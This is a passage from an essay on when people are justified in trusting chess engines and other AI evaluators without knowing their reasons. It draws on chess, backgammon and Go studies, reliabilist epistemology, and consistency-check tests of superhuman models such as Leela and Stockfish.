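Players largely accept this. In the 2024 commentary, a former challenger for the world title said that ten years earlier, with an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge, he would have faced a supercomputer without fear, but that he was no longer sure his help would add anything. Vincent Keymer, a top-20 player, has said that human players can no longer correct engines. Chess players now also use the concept of "accuracy", which measures how closely a player's moves agree with the engine's evaluations. Anicker writes that nobody used it in chess until a few years ago.

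Commentators at the 2013 world chess championship deliberately worked without engines to give viewers a human view of the games, but any viewer running an engine at home could immediately refute them. From 2014, broadcasts showed a bar with the engine's score but not its recommended moves. Commentators now usually look at the bar first, build an explanation to fit it, and withdraw the explanation if the bar moves the other way. When they want to praise a move that the engine rejects, they call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that Anicker found 24 times.

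Spectators gained the most from chess engines. A beginner can now see at once that a world champion has blundered, although he may have no idea what the blunder was. Some presenters who are weak players themselves make a living by turning engine analysis into dramatic stories. Anicker thinks this has helped chess flourish, because its audience cares more about the struggle between two people than about correct moves.

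His evidence is better for public commentary than for private analysis. A commentator with a score bar on the screen has good reason to defer to it, while a player analysing at home may dispute the scores more, as Anand does with some opening moves. The material is also uneven, with 14 hours from 2013 and 24 to 30 hours from each later tournament.

### Backgammon and Go

Backgammon players, who race their pieces around a board according to rolls of the dice, had a similar experience before chess players did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. After each move it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted towards the actual result.

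TD-Gammon played some opening rolls differently from the experts. With a 4-1, for example, many experts used to leave a single piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to protect it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead separated the two pieces furthest from home. Experts checked its moves with *rollouts*, in which a program plays the same position to the end many times with fresh dice and averages the results. TD-Gammon's moves did better on average, and tournament players changed their habits.

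Players could hardly have settled the question from experience. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the uncertainty in an average of 10,000 games is about 0.01, which is low enough to detect fairly small differences between two moves but not very small ones. An opening roll of 4-1 comes up in one game in fifteen, so a player would need 150,000 games to see it 10,000 times. A rollout can quickly play the position that many times and give the size of the advantage, but it gives no reason for it. The result also depends partly on the program, because any mistakes it makes while playing both sides affect the average.

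In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. To measure the quality of a move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chances of winning after that move and after the program's own choice, then compared the two. They counted a move as novel if it produced a sequence that had not occurred before in the recorded games.

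After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals made better decisions and played novel moves more often. Scientific American reported that novel moves also contributed more to decision quality than familiar ones.

A player who copies the program automatically scores high on this measure. Shin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the moves that matched the program's choice, and both quality and novelty still rose. They also concluded that memorised sequences could not fully account for the improvement. This suggests that players learned something they could use in positions the program had not shown them. But the study compares periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed. The researchers write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

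An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that players seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning processes. A Go program doesn't give explanations in words, so "reasoning" here must mean something like its candidate moves, their estimated winning chances and the predicted continuations. A chess player gets roughly the same information when exploring a position with an engine.

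### When people follow the advice

Professionals know how strong Stockfish is, but people in experiments often have to decide whether to follow a program they know little about. In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and learned how good that choice was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. In one condition, 80 per cent of the AI's suggestions were correct at first and 20 per cent were correct later. The other condition reversed the order.

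*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work finding that people's confidence in themselves may affect whether they follow an AI's advice more than their trust in the AI does. If so, a player who doubts himself may accept a poor suggestion even if he doesn't think highly of its source. In the 2025 study's own experiments with generative AI, people who relied more on the AI's advice also gained more confidence, both in the AI and in themselves. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to take a user's growing confidence as a sign that he understands more.

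*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) examined chess advice that came with explanations. People who knew more about the game trusted the system less. The paper concluded that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people with little expertise. This may be because beginners can't check a chess explanation any better than they can check a score. The low trust among experts is consistent with the deference that Anicker describes, because Stockfish has earned its reputation over many years, while an experimental system has none.

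People can also overrate a program because its choices surprise them. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang had people share control of a game with an AI partner. On each turn, one of them picked the type of piece and the other picked the move. The AI was only as strong as an intermediate club player, rated about 1500, but Yang did not tell the participants this. Most of them distrusted it, yet some took its unexpected moves as signs of superior insight. With only eight participants, rated from 400 to 2200, the study can't show how common this reaction is.

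### Better results and better understanding

A player can get much better results with an engine without getting better at chess. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2022) compared people's performance when playing alone and when playing with engines. Success with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to a person's own strength, so using an engine well is apparently a separate skill. Researchers have to test people without the engine to find out whether they have learned from it.

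*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares chess players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who had to wait until about 1989. The working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games, though the project page lists over 20,000 players and 500,000 games. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, or about 1.6 extra points per hundred games against a previously equal opponent. Many people with access never bought a computer, so the effect on those who trained with one was probably larger.

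The gains went mainly to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time, and to those who had few opportunities to play other people. But players with access to computers were worse at exploiting their opponents' blunders, apparently because machines don't make the careless mistakes that people do. Players used these machines mostly as opponents, so they still had to think about every move, unlike someone who reads a score off a screen.

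Whether chess players benefit from an engine's feedback depends on which of their games they ask about. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure, but feedback on successes lowered their later performance, while feedback on failures raised it.

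Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes the most direct test of learning, a 12-week experiment with more than 200 students in chess clubs. All the students played against an engine set to their level, and the program alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. The students with the button improved by 30 per cent, and those without it by 64 per cent. The difference remained in tests several weeks later.

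At first the students used the button sparingly, but by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves. Strong players overused it too. In interviews, students said they knew it would hurt their learning. The experiment had no group without AI help, so it doesn't show that the button was worse than ordinary training. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, which may explain some of the gap.

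However, a lack of reasons can't explain the result. Poulidis reports in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the button revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. These students could read a reason whenever they wanted one, but they still learned less than half as much as students who had to look for the move first.

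## When is it justified to believe a verdict without knowing the reason?

A player who guesses that a position is lost may be right without having good grounds for the belief. Philosophers call a belief *justified* when its holder formed it properly, and they have traditionally treated justification as part of what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. They disagree about whether a belief can be justified when its holder cannot say why it is likely to be true.

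### Reliable processes and accessible reasons

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view called *reliabilism*. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and wishful thinking and guesswork as unreliable ones. Reliabilism does not specify what share of a process's beliefs must be true, though it must be well above half.

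Goldman's second rule is that a belief inferred from other beliefs is justified only if those other beliefs are justified too. A player who sees a score of +5 and concludes that White is winning makes such an inference. If he enters positions carelessly, he isn't justified in believing that the engine has scored the right position, so his conclusion is unjustified too, however good the engine is.

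Under either rule, the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour thought this was a mistake, and invented a clairvoyant called Norman to show why. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable, but he has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but Norman is not aware of any reason for holding it. BonJour concluded that Norman is not justified, because a believer needs some reason that is accessible to him.

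Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, goes through the cases that lead up to Norman. Samantha is also clairvoyant, but has good evidence that the President is not where she believes he is. Casper has often tested his power and never managed to confirm it, and Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that clairvoyance doesn't exist. A reliabilist can deny that these three beliefs are justified by requiring that the believer have no good reasons against the belief or its source. Norman has no such reasons, so this requirement doesn't rule out his belief.

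BonJour also imagines that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour thinks that if Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, the rational choice would be the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails.

One reliabilist reply is that people judge such cases by comparing the process with others they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones, so Norman seems unjustified even to someone who has just read that his power works. This may explain the reaction, but it doesn't settle whether it is correct.

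A better reply, which Hauptli takes from Robert Fogelin, is that BonJour asks for too much. People can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart, through a sense most of them have never heard of, and nobody thinks they are irresponsible for trusting it.

Philosophers also often discuss chicken sexers, the hatchery workers who sort day-old chicks by sex very quickly and with few errors. Real sexers look for small differences in the chick's vent, and the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar showed in 1987 that brief written instructions could bring novices to about expert level on photographs. In the philosophers' version, however, the sexers can't say how they do it.

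But even the sexer in the story is better off than Norman, because the chicks grow up and people find out how many he got right. Once he hears the results, he has a reason to trust his next judgement, although he still can't say what about the chick in his hand supports it. Goldman and BonJour would disagree only about a sexer who has become accurate but hasn't yet heard his results.

A chess player could be in the same situation. Suppose he installs an app from an unknown maker and believes the first score it shows him. The app happens to run Stockfish, so the score comes from a reliable process, but for all he knows the app produces random numbers. He is justified on Goldman's original principle but not on BonJour's view.

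BonJour accepts that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. Chess players use Stockfish in roughly this way. Most know its results against humans and other engines, and many have often played out a puzzling line and found that the engine was right. So on both views a player can be justified in believing an engine, as long as his evidence covers the kind of position in front of him.

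An engine's results show that it chooses better moves than its opponents, so a player has good reason to prefer its judgement to his own. But the results don't show how often its verdicts are right, because an engine can misjudge a position and still beat opponents who misjudge it too.

### Computational reliabilism

Scientists have a similar problem with computer simulations, such as those that calculate how an epidemic will develop. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) identifies two ways this can happen, both of which apply to a chess engine's search. The person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too fast. Or they may have every step but not enough time to check them all, as can happen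 with very long mathematical proofs.

Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies Goldman's principle to computers. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. If justification required checking the steps, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine tastes no better than a good espresso from an unreliable one, but the reliable machine is more likely to make the next cup good too.

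Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point: a researcher who claims that a test shows a simulation to be reliable must give reasons for trusting the test. Someone who simply believes the simulation's result doesn't have to justify the method behind it. In chess, for example, a player might check a Stockfish score by letting Stockfish play out the line. If the score stays the same, he has learned that the engine is consistent, but he needs a check that doesn't share its mistakes to learn whether it is right. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of tests and reasons ends.

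They list four sources of evidence for reliability. The strongest is *verification and validation*. Verification checks that the program solves the equations its designers meant it to solve, and validation checks its results against the world. For a chess engine, verification would include checking that it generates only legal moves, and validation could mean comparing its verdicts with tablebases.

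Another source is *robustness*, or agreement between models built in different ways. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other moved populations between regions. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that a 5 to 10 per cent larger share of the population would be infected, because it left out the detailed pattern of contacts. The agreement was therefore a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size. Agreement between Stockfish and Leela supports a verdict in the same way, but less strongly now that Stockfish's training data includes Leela's scores.

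The remaining sources are expert knowledge and the history of what has worked and failed in similar programs. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicators*. The first type concerns technical performance, such as error rates and how the developers handled the data. The second concerns whether the program makes proper use of relevant scientific knowledge, and the third concerns whether other people have examined, tested and debated its results.

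Durán argues that good performance is not enough to justify believing a verdict. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had picked up a real pattern in the original photographs. But Durán points out that crime is a legal and social category, and that the program had no connection to anything researchers know about crime. Nobody was justified in concluding from a face that the person was a criminal, however well the program matched the labels.

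This problem affects chess much less, because the rules define a win. If an engine correctly predicts the result under perfect play, its answer is right, and nobody needs to ask whether "won" was the right category.

The face classifier is also Durán's main example of why *transparency*, showing how a program gets from input to output, doesn't justify believing the output. If the programmers had traced a result to the distance between a man's eyes, that would explain why the program called him a criminal, but it wouldn't make the result any more likely to be true. Durán considers it circular to support a program's output by citing the program's own functions.

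He is right that an account of a program's inner workings can't justify its output by itself. But it can give someone a reason to reject the output. For example, a reader who learned that the program was measuring eyes would have good grounds to distrust it. Computational reliabilism can accommodate this by treating knowledge of the inner workings as one more piece of evidence, which a user may or may not have.

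A larger weakness is that Durán doesn't explain how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. He says this depends on the context and on the goals of the people involved, so two careful users with the same evidence could disagree about whether a program is reliable enough.

### Which cases does the record cover?

Reliability is a property of a type of process, and the process behind any one verdict belongs to many types. A score on a chess player's phone is a Stockfish score, a score after two seconds of search, and perhaps a score for a blocked position with few pawn moves left. The share of correct verdicts may differ between these types. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which type to judge by the *generality problem*, and they have no agreed solution.

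Suppose a chess engine judges whether White can force a win. It is correct in 98 per cent of ordinary positions but only 60 per cent of some unusual class, which makes up one position in fifty, so it is correct 97.2 per cent of the time overall. A player who knows only the overall figure will trust the engine about the right amount in ordinary positions and far too much in the unusual ones. Engines have a few known weak spots of this kind.

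The record for a narrower class of positions is more relevant to the current one, but it contains fewer checked cases, and a class that contains only the current position has none. An engine that errs one time in ten will still get 25 verdicts in a row right about 7 per cent of the time, so a perfect record on 25 positions is weak evidence of a lower error rate.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine. A study might compare a program with doctors across the whole population, in the local community or among patients with one disease. These comparisons could favour different sides, and there may be no obvious reason to choose one comparison over the others.

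Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, what local doctors thought best. The American record was no longer enough to justify following the program, though the mismatch doesn't prove that the doctors were right.

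A program's track record also covers only the question the program was answering. Durán discusses a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, given the care those patients received. But doctors read the prediction as assuming that everyone received the same care, so they could have drawn the dangerous conclusion that asthma patients needed less of it. A club player makes a milder version of this mistake when he takes a chess engine's evaluation of 0.00 to mean that he can easily draw the position.

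### What happens when the engine changes?

A track record also belongs to a particular version of a program. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical details for another patient and receives a different diagnosis. Hatherley calls it *update opacity* when even experts can't say why the two versions give different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell whether the change corrects an old error or introduces a new one. A human adviser may also change his mind, but the doctor can ask him why.

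When a new version of an engine disagrees with the old one, tests showing that the new version is better give a player some reason to believe it, but less than it might seem. Suppose the old version is right on 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions and the new one on 97. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on eight questions, and the new version is right on five of these and the old one on three. If they share some mistakes, they disagree less often and the new version is right in a larger share of the disagreements. So a player who always trusts the new version will be right in at least 62.5 per cent of them, but up to three of the old version's correct verdicts have become wrong, and he doesn't know which.

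Developers can measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it could be as low as 92 out of 95, or 96.8 per cent. Hatherley reports that forcing this score up tends to limit how much an update can improve a program. But sudden changes also cause problems, because people learn from experience when to trust a program and when to ignore it. Research has found that how well people and programs perform together can drop sharply after an update and recover only once users have adjusted.

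### What should an expert do when the machine disagrees?

The doctor has examined the patient and prefers one treatment, but the program recommends another and she can't question it. Hatherley calls this the *reconciliation problem*. Computational reliabilism suggests that she should defer to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that cases where this is clear are rare, if they exist at all. In most chess positions it is clear, and we can calculate what deference achieves there.

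Take the engine described above, which is right 98 per cent of the time in ordinary positions. Let the expert be right 70 per cent of the time, and assume that their errors are independent. The engine is right and the expert wrong in 0.98 × 0.30 = 29.4 per cent of positions. The expert is right and the engine wrong in 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4 per cent. They therefore disagree in 30.8 per cent of positions, and the engine is right in 29.4/30.8, or about 95 per cent, of the disagreements. The result is very different in the unusual class if the expert is right 90 per cent of the time there:

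| In 1,000 positions | Ordinary positions | Unusual class |
|---|---|---|
| Expert is right | 700 | 900 |
| Engine is right | 980 | 600 |
| They disagree | 308 | 420 |
| Engine is right when they disagree | 294 (95%) | 60 (14%) |

Errors are rarely independent in practice, since a position that is hard for one judge is often hard for the other. This hardly affects the conclusion, because with these success rates the engine must be right in at least 94 per cent of disagreements over ordinary positions and at most 20 per cent of disagreements over the unusual class, however the errors overlap.

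Whether the expert should trust himself or the engine therefore depends mostly on the kind of position. His confidence is a reason to overrule the engine only if he has found that he tends to be right when he feels confident. If he knows that engines do badly in that kind of position, he should trust himself even if he can't give a variation to support his view. This might also justify Anand's dismissal of that early bishop move, but only if grandmasters judge openings of that kind better than engines do, and nobody has shown that they do.

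### Can the two together do better than either alone?

An expert who can recognise the unusual class, and who follows the engine in ordinary positions and his own judgement in the unusual ones, is right in 97.8 per cent of all positions, compared with 97.2 per cent for the engine alone and 70.4 per cent for the expert alone. But if he can't recognise the class and overrules the engine in one disagreement out of ten, his success rate in ordinary positions falls from 98 per cent to about 95 per cent.

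Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss what it means when a person and a program together make fewer errors than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies that found it is uncommon. People often did better with AI help than without it, but on average the combination did not beat the better of the two working alone. It did significantly worse on prediction tasks and better on creative tasks such as producing text or images. Explanations and displays of the program's confidence didn't reliably help.

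Ferrario and colleagues no longer treat complementarity as the goal of working with AI, but as one indicator that the combined process is reliable. This matters to people who receive the result without taking part, such as a patient whose doctor used a program or a chess pupil whose trainer prepared an opening file with Stockfish. The pupil can't judge the engine or the trainer's use of it, but has some reason to believe the file if the trainer's work with the engine has regularly turned out better than the engine's own suggestions.

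Complementarity, where two judges do better together than either does alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify believing a verdict without knowing the reason. No partner can improve on a perfect program, so a trainer who always copied one would be completely reliable without achieving complementarity. Two very poor judges may do slightly better together than apart and still be wrong most of the time.

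Any improvement also takes resources. In one example from Ferrario and colleagues, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition program are both accurate and usually agree. Combining their judgements improves the results slightly, but every extra round of checking takes up the examiner's time and delays court cases. They suggest converting the resources the interaction uses into the same units as error, then subtracting them from the reduction in error. In the chess example, the expert's supervision prevents 6 errors in 1,000 positions. That may be worthwhile for a world championship match but probably not for a club game.

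Ferrario and colleagues also respond to recent criticisms by Ramón Alvarado, who argues that a program's internal properties are important and that its failures are hard to diagnose from outside. They reply that knowledge of the internals can count as evidence, and that monitoring and clear rules for reporting problems can make failures detectable. But monitoring may show that a program has started to fail without showing why, so Alvarado's criticism about diagnosis still partly holds.

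### Deferring to a person and deferring to a machine

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson has a good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. He argued that relying on an expert in this way can be more rational than thinking for oneself. His examples included a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it.

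Hardwig's argument requires that someone else has reasons for the verdict, and with a chess engine that may not be true. When Anand played the rook move that Wojtaszek had found overnight, he could assume that his trainer had looked at the alternatives and could say what was wrong with them. A player who trusts an engine's score for a quiet position can't assume this, because perhaps nobody has a reason of that kind. Trust in engines therefore has to rest on their track record.

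Goldman's later paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. An engine's only arguments are its lines of moves. But its track record is far better evidence than that of most human experts, because engines play thousands of public games under controlled conditions.

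Goldman also warned against simply counting the experts on each side. If one expert would repeat whatever another believed, true or false, his agreement adds no evidence. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, when Stockfish and Leela agree.

Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that when someone conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working things out himself, the authority's belief should replace his own reasons and not merely add to them. In the example above, this is good advice about what to believe in ordinary positions, since overruling the engine without special knowledge can only make the expert less accurate. But his own opinion is still informative, because the engine's verdict is right about 99 per cent of the time when he agrees with it and 95 per cent when he disagrees. An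 expert who discards his own judgement will believe the same verdicts but won't know which ones to check first. He may also lose the ability to notice when he has reached a position where the engine is weak.

### What a justified belief leaves out

BonJour wrote that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion" (quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*). A reliabilist can accept this and still hold that a belief can be justified without a reason. But if a person doesn't need a reason for a justified belief, this raises the question of what he gains from having one.

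One thing he gains is understanding. The Greek word *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", can mean either knowledge or understanding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) notes. A player who understands why a position is lost knows which of its features matter and what would happen if they changed. Speelman had a justified belief about his rook ending as soon as he looked it up in the tablebase, but he came to understand part of it only after he worked out why one defence failed.

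This understanding also helps with new cases. The tablebase's verdict applies to only one position, so if a pawn moves one square, the player has to look up the new position. If he knows that the defender needs room to give check, he can form a sensible opinion about endings he has never seen, even during a game.

A person can sometimes judge new cases without being able to state a reason. The young Anand could find good moves in new positions without being able to explain them, and a chicken sexer can tell the sex of chicks he has never seen before. Both have learned to make the judgement themselves. Someone who only consults an engine hasn't, even if he is justified in accepting every verdict.

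A person who believes a verdict may also have to defend it. Ferrario and colleagues' forensic examiner must defend her conclusion in court, where she can't answer every question from the other side by citing the program's good record. A chess trainer faces less scrutiny, but a pupil may still ask why he should avoid a natural-looking move. Stockfish's score of −2 may fully justify the trainer's belief that the move is bad, but it gives the pupil no reasoning to dispute. If the score is wrong, neither of them can trace the mistake to a step in the reasoning.

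## How can an evaluator be tested when no human can judge it?

In most positions where a person and a strong chess engine disagree, the person is more likely to be wrong. Testers therefore need evidence of error that doesn't depend on their own judgement. They can get it from game results, tablebases, a longer search, a different engine or the rules of logic. Durán and Formanek's theory requires evidence of this kind before anyone relies on a program. However, each of these tests misses some kinds of mistake.

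### Game results and exact answers

Programmers mostly test engines by having them play each other. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish Chess Computer Association does this on standard hardware. Such tests measure overall strength very well. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2747 and Stockfish 18 at 3692. By the Elo formula, the old version should score less than half a point in 100 games against the new one. The old version still judged many positions correctly, but the game results don't show which ones.

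A lost game shows that the loser made a mistake, and a stronger judge can look for it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts that Daniel King found two decisive positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged in a loss to AlphaZero. It then tested later engines on these positions, and Stockfish 12 and 14 both scored one of them as equal. Nobody can examine the strongest current engine in this way until a stronger one exists.

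Tablebases avoid this problem because their answers are exact. A tester could take thousands of seven-piece positions, switch off the engine's access to tablebases, decide what score counts as predicting a win, and count how often the engine's evaluation disagrees with the tablebase.

This would give a true error rate, but only for endings with few pieces. The rate could be quite different with 25 pieces on the board. The measured rate would also depend on which positions the tester chose, since one side is hopelessly behind in many endings and any engine will get those right.

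### A longer search or a different engine

A player who doubts a score can let the engine run longer. If the score changes from +0.40 to −1.50, he should no longer rely on the first figure. If it stays the same, he has learned less, because a longer search may only reach more positions that the same evaluation misjudges. *Impartial Games* (2022) found one source of such errors in Leela, which has difficulty finding the winning move in some positions where the answer depends on parity, meaning whether some quantity is odd or even.

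A second chess engine, built differently, may not share the first one's weaknesses, so comparing the two can expose errors. If one engine evaluates a position as a forced win for White and the other evaluates it as a draw, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because both engines may make the same error. Suppose two engines judge whether White can force a win, and each is wrong in one position in 100. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in only about one position in 10,000. But if there is also a class of positions that both engines always misjudge, and it makes up one position in 100, then about one in 100 of the verdicts they agree on is wrong, and comparing the engines will never reveal the class.

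### Checking whether the verdicts fit together

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find a model's errors without a judge better than the model. The tester asks related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a known way. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should have given it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If he gave it only 40 per cent, at least one of his forecasts was wrong, although the test can't show which.

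In general, if some inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … stand in a relation *P*, the correct answers must stand in a relation *Q*. A program *f* is consistent if

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

for all inputs, so a single counterexample proves that at least one answer is wrong. Software engineers already used this idea under the name *metamorphic testing*, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes as a response to the difficulty of checking individual outputs.

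Fluri and colleagues tested four rules in chess:

- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it should change nothing. (Pawns move in only one direction, so the rule fails when they are present.)
- If White and Black swap positions, the evaluation should swap with them.
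- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave the evaluation roughly the same. A small change is acceptable here, because uncertainty decreases as the game goes on.

Leela examined 400 positions (nodes) per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its scores ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The checks with rotated and mirrored boards used 200,000 artificial positions, and the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games.

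| Check on Leela | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is the gap between a certain draw and a position that a player wins half the time and draws the other half. Leela's evaluations were off by more than this in about 180 of the artificial positions. They were also off by more than this in about 120 of the positions from master games after Leela's own recommended move. The rate for rotated and mirrored boards is higher partly because the researchers tried seven versions of each board and recorded the largest difference.

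In one master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated his chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A novice who couldn't evaluate either position would still know that the estimates couldn't both be right.

Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. If this pattern continued, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

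Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. They then exchanged pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, random testing found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 per cent of positions, while three runs of the search found them in 0.08 to 0.2 per cent. A low failure rate in a random sample therefore doesn't mean that failures are hard to find by searching.

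Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. To roughly match Leela's playing strength, the researchers had it search about 81,000 nodes with the neural network and more than a million with the old handwritten evaluation. The handwritten version was more consistent. Playing the recommended move changed its score by more than 0.25 in 1.6 per cent of positions, compared with 5.1 per cent for the network. It lost this advantage when limited to 81,000 nodes, so the advantage probably came from the extra search. The figures for Stockfish and Leela aren't comparable, because Stockfish rounds a very likely win up to a certain one.

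The method also works in fields with no equivalent of a tablebase. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 100 per cent, but in 10.9 per cent of cases the total was off by more than 20 points. They also asked the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

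### Why a consistent program can still be wrong

A program that scored every chess position as 0.00 would pass all four checks. An engine would also always pass the swapped-sides check if it turned every position around so that White is to move before scoring it. The two scores would match even if they were wrong.

Improving a model on one check may not improve it on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its large failures on such pairs fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failures on reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. They warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple checks.

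*Beyond Accuracy* later applied the same logic to language models that evaluate chess positions, testing whether their answers depend on the position or on the way it is written down. The paper also describes how Méndez and colleagues checked Stockfish with symmetric positions and swapped colours. All these tests can reveal contradictions, but none can catch a program that makes the same mistake every time.

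### Fortresses

Chess engines do make mistakes of that kind in *fortresses*, positions in which one side is far ahead in material but can't make progress. *Why You Should Not Trust Chess Engines Blindly*, by Pasini and Grigoryan, gives an example from an endgame by the composer Vlasenko. White has a bishop that moves only on dark squares, and a pawn about to become a queen. The engine's top-ranked move puts the bishop on the square h6. White then promotes the pawn, Black's knight captures the new queen, and the bishop captures the knight.

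White now has a bishop against two weak pawns, which he can easily win. But he can't promote any of his remaining pawns without first removing the black pawn on b7. That square is light, so the bishop can never attack it, and Black protects the pawn by moving his king back and forth between a8 and b8. If White stops the king from returning to b8 while it is on a8, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by *stalemate*.

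The engine scored this drawn position at about +5. It also gave about +5 to every White move in the starting position, although one of them wins. The winning move, bishop to f4, shuts the black king out, and in the main variation White later has to promote his pawn to a knight rather than a queen. A player who trusted the engine would have missed the win, and the recommended-move check would not have detected the mistake, because the score was about +5 both before and after it.

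A person can judge this position better than the engine because the reason for the draw is short. Pasini and Grigoryan explain that the engine keeps finding moves that lose nothing, and that it recognises a draw only when the same position occurs three times or the *fifty-move rule* applies. Under that rule, a player can claim a draw after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The engine would have to search 100 plies ahead to reach that point, and a single pawn move restarts the count.

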